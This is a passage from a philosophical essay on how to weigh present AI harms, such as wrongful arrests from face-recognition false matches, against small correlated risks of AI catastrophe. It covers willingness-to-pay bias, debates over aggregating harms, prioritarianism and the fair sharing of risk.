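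Concern for the far future also doesn't commit anyone to ranking ordinary lives this way. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. A more expansive form holds that far-future effects determine the value of our options in nearly all choices. Beckstead's comparison needs something close to the expansive form, since it applies far-future considerations to everyday decisions about whose life to save. Someone could accept only the minimal form, prioritize preventing extinction, and still give equal weight to a life in Lagos and a life in London.

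Even if the ripple effects were as Beckstead suggested, they would depend on a person's productivity, not on minority status. Harm to a young Black engineer would count for more than harm to a retired white millionaire. But many minority groups are poorer than average, so in practice harms to them would often count for less. Where discrimination caused that poverty, its victims would get less protection because of a past injustice.

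### Willingness to pay

Economists often measure a harm by the most a person would pay to avoid it. This measure ignores race and sex, but it gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a rich worker and a poor worker face the same injury, and losing a given percentage of income is equally bad for both. If the injury is as bad for each of them as losing 1 percent of a year's income, it is equally bad for both, but the rich worker would pay more to avoid it.

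| | Lower-paid worker | Higher-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Most the worker would pay to avoid the injury | $200 | $2,000 |
| Weight given to each dollar | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted value of the injury | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The injuries are equally bad, but measured by willingness to pay, the higher-paid worker's injury counts ten times as much. A $1,000 repair that prevents one injury would pass a cost-benefit test only if it protected the higher-paid worker. The weights in the third row correct this by counting each of the lower-paid worker's dollars ten times, because a dollar makes ten times as much difference to that worker.

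The lower-paid worker would rather have $1,000 in cash than a repair worth $200 to him, which is the usual defense of the unweighted figures. His preference is a good reason to give him the cash, but a poor reason for the company to skip the repair and keep the money. For deaths, US federal agencies generally avoid this problem by assigning the same average value to every life a regulation saves.

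Willingness to pay also shows why anonymity alone isn't enough. If the two workers swapped incomes as well as injuries, the larger figure would move to the other person, so the measure passes the swap test. But it violates Singer's principle, because it gives different weights to similar interests in avoiding the same injury.

Any measure of harm in money has a similar bias. The Delphi study of 272 experts used $100 billion in losses as one of its thresholds for a catastrophe. A disaster would have to ruin many more people in a poor country than in a rich one to reach that threshold. Its separate threshold of a million deaths does not have this bias.

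### Whittaker's charge of hidden partiality

Meredith Whittaker complains that a focus on catastrophe in effect discounts harms to minorities. In the interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that the arguments about existential risk imply waiting until the most privileged people are in danger "before we consider a risk big enough to care about". The following six steps set out her reasoning and a conclusion that readers may draw from it.

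1. AI already threatens the lives and livelihoods of people with little power.
2. These harms mostly spare the most privileged people, whereas an AI takeover would not.
3. Influential people pay more attention to takeover than to present AI harms.
4. They do so because takeover threatens the privileged.
5. Therefore their priorities treat harms to less powerful people as unimportant until the privileged share them.
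6. Therefore takeover does not deserve priority.

Whittaker has a separate reason for accepting step 6, which is that she doubts a takeover could happen. She told Fast Company that people can still unplug the servers. That argument is about probability, and it would be no stronger or weaker if a takeover threatened only the poor.

There is some evidence for step 3. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political attention in several jurisdictions focuses on speculative future systems, and cites Britain's AI Security Institute, whose mandate centers on extreme risks. But it also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act is meant to regulate present harms and has a section on future ones, so the pattern varies from place to place.

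Step 4 is harder to establish, because people who expect a takeover to kill everyone would attend to it anyway. Preventing a takeover would also protect the people Whittaker is worried about, whatever the motives of those who prevented it.

### What a belief's origin shows

Even if step 4 is true and fear for themselves led influential people to worry about takeover, step 6 doesn't follow. Sidgwick thought that a theory that tries to discredit moral beliefs by explaining how they arose would have to show that the causes tended to make the beliefs false. Self-interest doesn't always do that. People who live beside a river worry more about floods than people on a hill, and they may also know more about floods.

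Motives matter more when we have to take somebody's word for something. Readers can check a published argument without knowing why its author wrote it, but there is no record of past AI takeovers against which to check Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent estimate. If a forecaster's estimates rose whenever a danger came closer to his own social circle, we should trust them less, but we shouldn't conclude that the danger is unreal. The same caution applies to critics who have built careers on present AI harms.

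A belief's origin can tell us more about selective attention, which can occur even when no one believes anything false. If researchers study only dangers that could affect people like themselves, their list of dangers may be incomplete even if every result is correct. Whittaker told Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI generally came from women, particularly Black women and other women of color, and that such people seem easy to ignore. If she is right, evidence about present AI harms reached decision-makers late. A funder who gave every victim equal weight but relied on the evidence available at the time would still have underestimated the harms.

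A reversal test can help detect whether people tolerate a harm because of who suffers it. The test changes only who the victims are, keeping the harm, the number of victims, the probability and the cost of prevention the same. For example, face recognition software might keep wrongly picking out judges and bank executives as suspects. Anyone who thinks police departments would then stop making arrests on uncorroborated matches has reason to suspect that the victims' low status explains some of the present tolerance.

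The test also works for catastrophes. Suppose two AI-assisted pandemics are equally likely and would each kill 100 million people, but one would spread across the world and the other would be confined to poor countries. A funder who would pay much less to prevent the one in poor countries can't justify the difference by the number of deaths, or by saying that the other threatens everyone, since neither would reach everyone. Critics of extinction research can similarly ask whether they would call an equally uncertain danger a distraction if it threatened only low-wage workers.

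The test relies on people's guesses about how they would behave, which are often wrong. Even a clear difference between reactions to powerful and powerless victims would not show which reaction was right, since people may pay too much attention to powerful victims, too little to powerless ones, or both. A funder who shows the usual bias, reacting less to harms to the powerless, has a reason to do more about those harms, but this does not change the probability or severity of an AI takeover.

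## Certain harm to a few against a small risk to everyone

A person who gives every victim equal weight can still put an AI catastrophe first because it would harm more people. This reasoning depends on aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people and comparing the totals. An impartial person can still reject aggregation, for example by denying that a lost hour for each of a million people can outweigh a year in jail for one. Philosophers who restrict aggregation can therefore argue for putting some present AI harms first without appealing to who the victims are.

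### Three views on adding up harms

Suppose a state government can afford to repair only one of two AI systems this year. Unless it repairs its face recognition software, ten innocent people will spend six months in jail. Unless it repairs its telephone assistant, millions of callers will each wait an extra ten minutes, and nothing worse will happen to any of them.

Full aggregation is the view that harms can be added up in every case. Six months is about 263,000 minutes, so the ten prisoners would lose a total of about 2.6 million minutes. If a minute in jail is 100 times as bad as a minute on hold, the waiting is worse in total once there are more than about 26 million callers. With 30 million callers, full aggregation implies that the state should repair the telephone assistant and let the ten people go to jail. A different weight for jail would change the number of callers needed, but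 some number would always be enough.

Many people find that hard to accept. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the best-known example, the Transmitter Room. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones at a television station and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, or leave him there for an hour until it ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching.

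Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports two deeper reasons for doubting that we should decide by such sums. One is the separateness of persons. Each of the 30 million callers loses ten minutes, but nobody loses the total of 300 million minutes. The other, which she takes from Frances Kamm, is that weighing trivial losses against a grave one disrespects the person facing the grave one.

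On a view with no aggregation, we compare people's claims one pair at a time and help whoever has the strongest. A claim is one person's moral reason for being helped or spared, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. No caller has a claim nearly as strong as a prisoner's, so the state should repair the face recognition software. But in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) points out a drawback of this method, which is that we would have to save one person from two broken legs rather than a million people from one broken leg each.

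John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that numbers don't matter even when everyone would suffer the same harm. In his example, David needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek argued that there is nobody for whom five survivors are better than one. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) describes a version by Weyma Lübbe, who would toss a coin because that gives all six people the highest equal chance. Lübbe would presumably also toss a coin between sparing ten people six months in jail and sparing one other person the same. Some institutions do something similar. Moreno notes that organ allocation rules in the United States and parts of Europe don't put patients who need several organs at the back of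 the queue, although the same organs could save more people who each need only one.

Partial aggregation is a compromise that lets lesser harms add up against a greater one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. The most popular version is Alex Voorhoeve's, which Francis sets out in four steps.

1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, as strong as the harm is serious.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
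3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We ignore claims that are not relevant.
4. We add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and choose the action that satisfies the greatest total.

Under this version, the state ignores the callers and repairs the face recognition software. If the second fault instead cut off welfare payments to 10,000 families for three months, the families' claims would probably be relevant and would outweigh those of the ten prisoners.

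Voorhoeve bases the relevance of a claim on how much a person may favor himself. We may refuse to make a large sacrifice for a stranger, but it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. So a person with a sore throat may not press a claim to treatment if a stranger would die as a result.

Restricting aggregation favors the victims of only some present AI harms, because not all of these harms are grave. Someone wrongly jailed has a strong claim, but if a hiring tool lowers candidates' chances by one or two percentage points on a single application, each candidate has a weak claim, however many candidates there are.

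### Horton's objections to partial aggregation

The philosopher Joe Horton thinks we should always aggregate. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, defends the importance of the restricted views but accepts that Horton has identified severe problems for partial aggregation in cases involving repeated choices and in cases involving risk. Examples with AI systems can illustrate both kinds of case.

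Suppose the state faces its repair decision 10,000 times, with the same 30 million callers each time and ten new prisoners. Under partial aggregation, the callers' waits never count, so the state helps the prisoners every time. By the end, the state has spared 100,000 people six months in jail, and each caller has spent more than two months on hold. If the state had decided all 10,000 cases at once, a loss of two months might have been relevant to a loss of six, and the state could have had to favor the callers. So the view can require opposite choices about the same gains and losses, depending on whether they come in one decision or many.

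A defender can reply that we should judge policies as a whole rather than one decision at a time. This helps when one agency makes all the decisions, but it is less clear what to do when thousands of agencies and donors decide separately.

Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get rid of a headache, despite a tiny chance of dying on the way. Now suppose a medical AI system can cure a billion people's headaches with a drug that has a one-in-100-million chance of killing each of them, independently of the others. Each person might think the risk worth taking, but about ten of them will die. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, we would have to refuse the drug on everyone's behalf, even if each person would accept it.

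One reply is to look at each person's prospects beforehand. Nobody then has a complaint against the drug, because taking it is in everyone's interest. This reply works, but it makes the strength of a claim depend on probability, which makes a large difference to how we weigh risks of catastrophe.

Partial aggregation can also produce circular rankings, as Francis acknowledges. Harms can be arranged by severity from ten minutes on hold to six months in jail, so that each is relevant to the next worse one. Enough people suffering any one harm outweigh a few suffering the next worse one, yet no number of people on hold outweighs one person in jail. Defenders can say that a claim's relevance depends on which other claims it is weighed against, so we should not expect a single ranking of all the options. But then adding a third option can change which of the first two is better.

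### Identified and statistical victims

When an outcome is uncertain, we can judge claims ex ante, by how a choice changes each particular person's prospects. We can also judge them ex post, by the outcomes people could end up with, including harms to people we cannot yet identify.

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the difference between ex ante and ex post claims with an example about five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will get the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk, so Bernard's claim is much stronger. Ex post, one person will die whichever way we use the medicine, so the two claims are equal. Bernard is an identified victim, and the unknown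 person is a statistical one.

Present AI harms are real and catastrophic risk is uncertain, but the ex ante approach does little to support giving present harms priority, because most of their future victims cannot be identified in advance either. The American Civil Liberties Union's list of wrongful arrests includes at least eight of the roughly 48 million Black Americans. A given Black American's chance of ending up on the list between 2019 and 2025 was roughly one in six million. Even if the true number of arrests were 100 times as high, the chance would be one in 60,000. Each person's ex ante claim against such an arrest is therefore weak.

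The claim of people wrongly arrested after false matches is much stronger ex post, because police will almost certainly arrest more innocent people this way, and each of them will lose a great deal. The ex ante approach gives strong claims only to people who already face a high risk, such as someone now in jail whose case a lawyer could reopen.

### A donor's choice between ten patients and AI research

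Curran applies these distinctions to a donor named Arthur. Arthur can pay either for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or for AI security research. Funding the research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country.

| | Each of the ten patients | Each of the 100 million residents |
|---|---|---|
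| Chance of death without Arthur's money | Almost 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of death with it | Almost 0 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Reduction | Almost 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Expected lives saved in the whole group | About 10 | 50 |

Full aggregation favors the research, since 50 is more than ten. But judged ex ante, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any resident's, so a view with no aggregation favors the patients. Partial aggregation does too, unless the residents' claims are relevant.

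To decide whether the residents' claims are relevant, Curran turns Voorhoeve's explanation into what she calls the sacrifice test. A claim to avoid a lesser harm is relevant to another person's claim to avoid a greater one only if someone could permissibly refuse to suffer the lesser harm to save that person from the greater one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. He can't see any cars, but there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him as he crosses. He still has to help the child. A claim to avoid a tiny risk of death therefore fails the test when the other person is likely to die. On this view, the residents' claims are no more relevant than claims to avoid headaches.

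The ex post approach looks more promising for AI research because it can count deaths among people nobody can name. Whether it does depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose first that each resident's risk is independent of everyone else's, so that about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. Arthur could be almost certain of saving more than ten lives, and he could tell the patients that more people would die if he saved them instead.

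But the risk of an AI disaster is correlated, meaning that a disaster strikes everyone exposed or no one. Either 100 million people die or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. The chance that Arthur's money makes the difference is one in two million.

Ex post, Curran therefore counts 100 million separate claims against death and discounts each by how unlikely the research is to prevent that death. Each claim is again worth about half a millionth of a patient's. Arthur can't tell the patients that he expects to save anyone else by letting them die, since he is almost sure he won't. Curran concludes that counting the residents' claims would be disrespectful to the patients, as it was in the ordinary cases of trivial harm.

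| View | Independent risk | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | AI research | AI research |
| No aggregation or partial aggregation, ex ante | Ten patients | Ten patients |
| No aggregation, ex post | Depends on how the view breaks ties between equal claims | Ten patients |
| Partial aggregation, ex post | AI research | Ten patients |

A supporter of AI research could first decide which claims are relevant and then discount them for probability. One person's claim against death is relevant to another's, so all 100 million claims would count, and after discounting they would together be worth 50 deaths. Curran replies that this order would forbid too much. Suppose a new flight path saves many passengers time but creates a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If his claim against death counts at full strength when we decide what is relevant,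 the passengers' convenience doesn't count at all, and no airline could use the route however small the risk.

She also considers the objection that the risk in her example is unrealistically low. She answers that the size of the reduction matters, not the size of the original risk. Even people facing a large risk have weak claims if a donation can barely reduce it. She expects this to be usual for people in the far future, since we can rarely predict how our actions will affect them, though she allows exceptions such as money left in a trust.

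She is not sure which of two beliefs to give up. She finds it hard to believe that it is permissible to let one person die to spare others small inconveniences, but also hard to believe that it is wrong to work on catastrophic risks. Her argument would also count against much present spending on natural disasters. She suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that gives the answer we want in both kinds of cases.

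### Two related arguments

Heikkinen reaches a similar result with the case of Sarah, a donor who can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, which would certainly help about a thousand very poor households, or to an AI research institute, which would have a very small chance of greatly improving the lives of a vast number of future people. Heikkinen judges claims ex ante and concludes that the most plausible views that restrict aggregation would choose the households. The reason for judging claims ex ante comes from Johann Frick.

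In a simplified version of Frick's example, a million children will die unless they get one of two vaccines. The first leaves every child with a 1 percent risk of death. The second kills the 10,000 children who carry a known gene and protects all the others. About 10,000 children die either way, but the first vaccine seems clearly better. The ex ante approach explains why, since some children face certain death under the second vaccine and none do under the first. This shows that a 1 percent risk of death gives a child a weaker claim than certain death does. It doesn't show that the weaker claim is irrelevant, because the numbers of deaths are equal and adding up the claims wouldn't favor either vaccine.

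Moreno starts from the stricter view that numbers never count in themselves. Even on that view, she argues, a large number of people can matter indirectly, because it can make it likely that we help at least one person with a strong claim. She compares a ship with 1,000 people on board and 1,000 people with a deadly disease. In each case we can lower everyone's chance of dying by one in 1,000, which saves one life in expectation. With the ship, the chance of saving anybody is 0.1 percent, because all survive or none do. With the disease, where the risks are independent, it is

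1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63.

AI risk resembles the ship. Moreno concludes that a view without aggregation probably favors people alive now or in the next few centuries over the far future. But she concedes that even someone who rejects aggregation can support reducing an extinction risk if we can reduce it by enough. All three philosophers' conclusions therefore depend on how much difference a given effort makes.

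### Why small risks of death may still count

Francis accepts partial aggregation but rejects the conclusion his opponents draw from it. In his main example, 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation. The usual ex ante and ex post approaches both favor the Texans, but Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers.

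He objects to the ex ante approach with a case in which a lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 people or one Californian named Ted. Before the draw, each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so under the ex ante approach we would disregard them all and save Ted, even though we know that 800 people will die as a result. The philosopher Bastian Steuwer defends this answer because the choice does give eight million people a small risk each. Francis replies that it also leaves 800 people dead, and that both descriptions are true.

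Frick responds to such cases by saying that individual claims are only one part of morality, and that we also have reasons to do more good overall. These reasons could favor the 800. But as Francis points out, they can't be reasons to add up every benefit, because then enough headaches would again outweigh a death. So Frick still needs a rule for when benefits add up under risk, which is the problem he started with.

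The lottery is a powerful objection to the ex ante approach but not to Curran's ex post argument, because in the lottery 800 people are certain to die if we save Ted, while in her example almost certainly no resident will die whatever Arthur does. Francis's separate objection to the ex post approach is that it fails to respect the separateness of persons. He concludes that a claim against a small risk of death must be relevant to a claim against certain death. The small probability weakens the first claim but doesn't remove it, so enough such claims can together outweigh a claim against certain death.

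The island under the flight path is a challenge for this view, because if a tiny risk of death is still relevant to a certain death, it might seem to make the passengers' convenience irrelevant. We could avoid this result by letting the size of the possible harm decide whether a claim may be added to others, and letting the discounted claim decide which smaller claims it excludes. The islander's claim would then be too weak to exclude the passengers' claims, while the residents' claims in Arthur's case would still add up to 50 deaths. This would make the theory more complicated, since it would need two different measures of a claim's strength.

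### A cut of one percentage point

Arthur's money reduces each resident's risk by one in two million, roughly the risk of dying on a car trip of 50 to 100 miles in the United States. It is easy to agree that someone should accept such a risk to save a life. A government might be able to do much more. Suppose it could reduce every living person's risk of death in an AI disaster by one percentage point, which is 20,000 times the reduction Arthur's money provides each resident.

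The sacrifice test is then whether you may refuse to save a stranger from certain death if the rescue has a 1 percent chance of killing you. Most people would probably say you may. We admire people who take such risks for strangers, but we don't usually think everyone has to. Few people think anyone must give a kidney to a stranger, which carries a risk of death far below 1 percent, although the donor also loses an organ and goes through surgery. A claim against a 1 percent risk of death therefore seems to pass the test that Arthur's residents fail.

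Passing is not quite enough, because Curran presents the test as a necessary condition for relevance and not a sufficient one. If the claims are relevant, though, the numbers take over. Suppose *t* is the smallest reduction in risk that counts as relevant to a certain death. A program that reduces the risk of *N* people by *d* each then takes priority over saving *k* people from certain death if

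*d* ≥ *t* and *N* × *d* > *k*.

Arthur's research meets the second condition, since 50 is greater than 10, but not the first. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk for eight billion people would probably meet both. It would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than enough to outweigh ten patients.

Nobody has a convincing value for *t*, and any precise value has odd results. If *t* were 0.1 percent, a program that reduced everyone's risk by 0.09 percent would save 7.2 million lives in expectation and still lose to saving a single patient, while a slightly better program would outweigh millions of patients. A defender could make relevance a matter of degree, so that claims count for more as the risk reduction grows. But then very small reductions would count a little, and with billions of people that might be enough to favor AI research in more cases than the defender wants.

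Even a one-point reduction doesn't fully answer Curran's ex post argument. The risk is still correlated, so there is a 99 percent chance that the program saves nobody. An official could not tell the ten patients that she expects other people to die if she saves them, but she could tell them that everyone alive faces a danger she couldn't reasonably ask anyone to accept for a stranger's sake. That seems respectful, which suggests it is too strict to require that she expect to save a life. Officials who build a flood wall against a once-in-a-century flood also expect the wall to save nobody in any given year.

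### One donor and a whole state

A state can reduce the risk more than one donor can, but the money it spends could also have helped more people in other ways. In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, AI poses a risk of several percent, and 20,000 donors like Arthur could each reduce it by one in two million. If their effects add up, together they would reduce the risk by one percentage point and save a million lives in expectation. They could instead use the same money to save 200,000 patients.

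A donor deciding alone should help ten patients, because reducing the risk by one in two million fails the sacrifice test. But the donors as a group should probably fund the research, because their combined one-point reduction passes the test and would save a million lives in expectation, more than the 200,000 patients they could help instead. In both cases, the research saves five times as many lives in expectation. This is the problem of repeated choices again, and here it affects how people give, because a donor who sees herself as part of a large joint effort would reach a different answer from one who considers only the effect of her own donation.

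A state also sets policies before anyone knows whom they will help. Moreno argues that citizens who reject aggregation could still agree in advance on a policy of saving the greater number, because it gives each of them a better chance of survival. Francis reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested something similar. In Arthur's example, if the ten patients could be any of the 100 million residents, paying for treatment would reduce each resident's risk by one in ten million. AI research would reduce it by one in two million, so everyone would prefer the research.

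People no longer agree when the harm is concentrated in one group. Suppose all ten patients will come from a minority of one million people. Treatment then reduces each member's risk by one in 100,000, 20 times as much as the research does. Members of the minority would prefer the treatment, and the other 99 million people would prefer the research. Members of any group with fewer than 20 million people would prefer the treatment if all ten patients came from it. If a minority already knows it bears the risk, a government therefore can't justify choosing the research to them by arguing that everyone would have agreed to it beforehand. It would have to rely openly on aggregation or find another reason.

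The same reasoning doesn't easily extend to future people. Moreno notes that people alive today already know which generation they belong to, so agreeing to prioritize the far more numerous people of the future would not be in their interest.

### Estimates of the risk of extinction

Whether a one-point reduction is possible depends partly on how large the risk is. The best-known estimates for extinction itself predate the current generation of AI systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave 0.38 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues (2024), surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, whose median answer was a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly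 permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, a government would have to remove a fifth of it to reduce it by one percentage point. If the risk is 3 percent, it would have to remove a third. If the risk is 0.38 percent, a one-point reduction is impossible because the whole risk is smaller than that. The figures also overstate the risk to many individuals, because an older person may die of something else before a disaster late in the century. Researchers who publish on AI have no proven skill at forecasting extinction, and superforecasters earned their records on questions that were resolved within a few years.

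The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, from late 2025, is newer but covers catastrophes far short of extinction. Its experts estimate that practical precautions would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 9.5 percentage points. Although that is far more than a one-point reduction, the precautions would reduce each person's risk of death by only about one in 84,000 if each catastrophe killed just a million people, the study's threshold, at random. That is about 24 times the reduction Arthur's money achieves for each resident, but less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

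It is unclear whether someone may refuse to take a one-in-84,000 risk of death to save a stranger, though Harry's duty to cross the road suggests that they may not. If the catastrophes were much larger, precautions would reduce each person's risk of death by more, and if one in 80 people were killed, the reduction would exceed a tenth of a percentage point. The Delphi study had no question about how many people would die. The older surveys had questions about extinction, but none about how much precautions would reduce the risk of it.

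## Priority for the worse off and the fair sharing of risk

Many philosophers think it matters how much a person had to begin with, as well as how much they stand to lose. That would give extra weight to harms to badly-off people. Others object when a few people bear a risk that everyone else escapes. Either idea could make a concentrated harm count for more than an equally large harm spread over the whole population.

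### How priority works

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit or loss matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) explained it by comparing well-being with money. An extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Similarly, prioritarians think an extra unit of well-being matters less morally when it goes to someone who already has plenty.

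The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who worked out the view in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), ranks outcomes by the sum

*g*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + *g*(*w*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *g*(*w*<sub>n</sub>),

where *w*<sub>1</sub> is the first person's well-being over a whole life, and so on. The function *g* is increasing and concave, which means that it always rises but gets flatter as it does.

The square root is a simple example. If someone at level 16 loses 7 units, the square root falls from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. If someone at level 100 loses 7 units, it falls from 10 to about 9.64, a loss of about 0.36. The first loss weighs about 2.8 times as much as the second. Other functions give more priority to the worse off, as the table shows.

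| Function | Loss of 7 from level 16 | Loss of 7 from level 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (no priority) | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| √*w* | 1 | 0.356 | 2.8 |
| log *w* | 0.575 | 0.073 | 7.9 |
| −1/*w* | 0.0486 | 0.00075 | 65 |

Prioritarianism doesn't specify which function to use, and Parfit accepted that we have to rely on judgment. He discussed Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who can move to a city, where a disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. In figures Parfit used for such cases, the city leaves the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10, and the suburb leaves them at 25 and 9. If we add the square roots of these figures, the suburb scores 8 and the city about 7.6. The city scores higher only with a function as steep as −1/*w*, and then barely. So someone can give priority to the worse off and still side with the better-off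 child when that child has much more to gain.

Priority can change the comparison between a certain harm to a few people and a small risk to everyone. In one version of the town with two faulty AI systems, the first system makes 30 people lose a year's work each, and the second has an expected loss of 40 years' work. Suppose losing a year's work lowers anyone's level by 7 units, the 30 start at level 16, and everyone else in town starts at 100. If we measure each loss by the drop in the square root of the person's level, the first system's total is 30 and the second's expected total is about 14, so the first system is now worse.

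But with square roots and these levels, a harm to the 30 workers can't outweigh an expected loss to the others that is more than about 2.8 times as large. Priority for the worse off also needn't favor present AI harms in rich countries. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and even a poor American usually has a much higher income than they do.

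"Worse off" can refer to a person's whole life or to the present moment, and the choice also affects who gets priority. Parfit imagined a choice between treating a painful illness of the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, where the holidays would bring the greater benefit. Someone who chose the treatment would be giving priority to urgent needs rather than to the people whose lives go worst overall. A wealthy actress whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may be in great distress now and still be far better off over her lifetime than most people. Adler's version, which is based on whole lives, would measure her loss in full but then give it little weight.

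### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself also want to help the worse off, but for a different reason. They care how a person compares with others, while prioritarians care only about how well off the person is. Parfit illustrated the prioritarian view with the example of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

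The two views disagree about cases in which equality benefits nobody. Suppose face recognition software produces false matches in five of every 10,000 searches for Black suspects and one of every 10,000 for white suspects. The developer can't lower the first rate, so it makes the software less accurate for white suspects until the rates are equal. Black suspects are no safer, and more white people face wrongful arrest. If inequality is bad in itself, this change must be an improvement in one respect. Many people find that implication absurd, and Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see the change only as harming more people.

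Equal error rates might have good effects. For example, if more powerful people were at risk, they might press the police to stop using the software. But an egalitarian of this kind has to see something good in the change even if it has no such effects.

Egalitarians have two main replies to the levelling down objection. Moderate egalitarians say that levelling down always makes things worse all things considered, because the losses outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) answered that a theory can still be implausible in what it counts as an improvement in one respect. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection depends on the principle that nothing can be bad in any respect unless it is bad for someone, and that we should reject this principle. It seems bad, for example, if the cruelest people have better lives than the kindest,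 even when this is worse for nobody.

That example is about what people deserve, so one can accept it and still doubt that inequality is bad in itself. Other egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. Parfit called this view deontic. It avoids the levelling-down objection because it doesn't imply that levelling down is good in any way. Those who hold it can still condemn the original difference in error rates if the developer was careless or the police treated people unfairly.

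### Badly-off people and disadvantaged groups

Badly-off people have priority whatever group they belong to. A wrongful arrest of an unemployed white man can therefore have more weight than the same arrest of a Black surgeon. Membership in a minority is at best a proxy for being badly off, and it may be a weak one. Suppose 20 percent of a minority and 10 percent of the majority are at level 16, and everyone else is at 100. If losses are weighed by how much they reduce the square root of a person's level, a loss of 7 to a randomly chosen member of the minority weighs on average only about 15 percent more than the same loss to a randomly chosen member of the majority. The same loss weighs 2.8 times as much for a person at 16 as for a person at 100.

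The result of Adler's formula also does not depend on whether the victims belong to the same group. If 5,000 people at level 16 each lose 7 units, the weighted loss is 5,000 whether or not they share an ethnicity. Concentration matters to a prioritarian only when the losses fall on the same individuals.

In practice they often do, as Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argued in *Disadvantage* (2007). They say that disadvantages cluster, meaning that people who do badly in one respect, such as health, tend to do badly in others, such as work, housing and safety. They call some disadvantages "corrosive" because they cause further ones. Kimberlee Williams lost her job and six months of freedom after a false match, and someone in her position may then find it hard to pay rent or get another job. Wolff and de-Shalit think governments should try to break up such clusters, starting with the most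 corrosive disadvantages.

Clustering strengthens the case for priority because each further loss starts from a lower level. If two people at level 16 each lose 7 units, the weighted loss is 2. If one of them loses 7 units twice, it is about 2.6. Some AI systems could cause clustered losses. For example, when many employers use the same hiring model, it may reject the same applicants repeatedly. A count of rejections would be the same whether 100 people each lost one chance or one person lost 100.

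When disadvantages cluster in a group, membership becomes a better proxy for being badly off, but an imperfect one. An agency that knows an applicant's income, health and work history has little reason to guess from her ethnicity how badly off she is. Without such information about individuals, it may have to use group averages, and it will then overlook badly-off people in the majority.

### Ten people and one expected death

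Fairness can also concern how a risk is shared, even when everyone is equally well off. Suppose ten people work at a site, and the expected number of deaths is one.

- In case A, one known person dies.
- In case B, each person runs an independent 10 percent risk of death.
- In case C, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten die, and otherwise nobody does.

Everyone has the same 10 percent risk in B and C. In A, one person faces certain death and the others face no risk. The cases also differ in variance, the average squared distance between the actual number of deaths and the expected number. It is 0 in A, 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 in B, and 0.1 × 9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × 1<sup>2</sup> = 9 in C. An AI disaster that kills everyone or nobody resembles C, while a harm that we know will fall on particular people is closer to A.

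Risk equity, the aim of spreading the chance of harm evenly across people, counts against A. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) describes the typical problem with large projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group gets the benefits. Some AI systems have the same problem. For example, automated hiring tools save employers money, but their errors harm the applicants they wrongly reject.

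In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney showed that the wish to spread risk evenly can conflict with the wish to avoid catastrophes. To prove this for two people with independent risks of death *p* and *q*, let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) be the values of zero, one and two deaths.

1. The expected value is *u*(0) + (*p* + *q*)[*u*(1) − *u*(0)] + *pq*[*u*(2) − 2*u*(1) + *u*(0)].
2. Making the two risks more equal without changing their sum leaves the first two terms alone and increases *pq*. With risks of 20 percent and zero, *pq* is 0, and with two risks of 10 percent it is 0.01.
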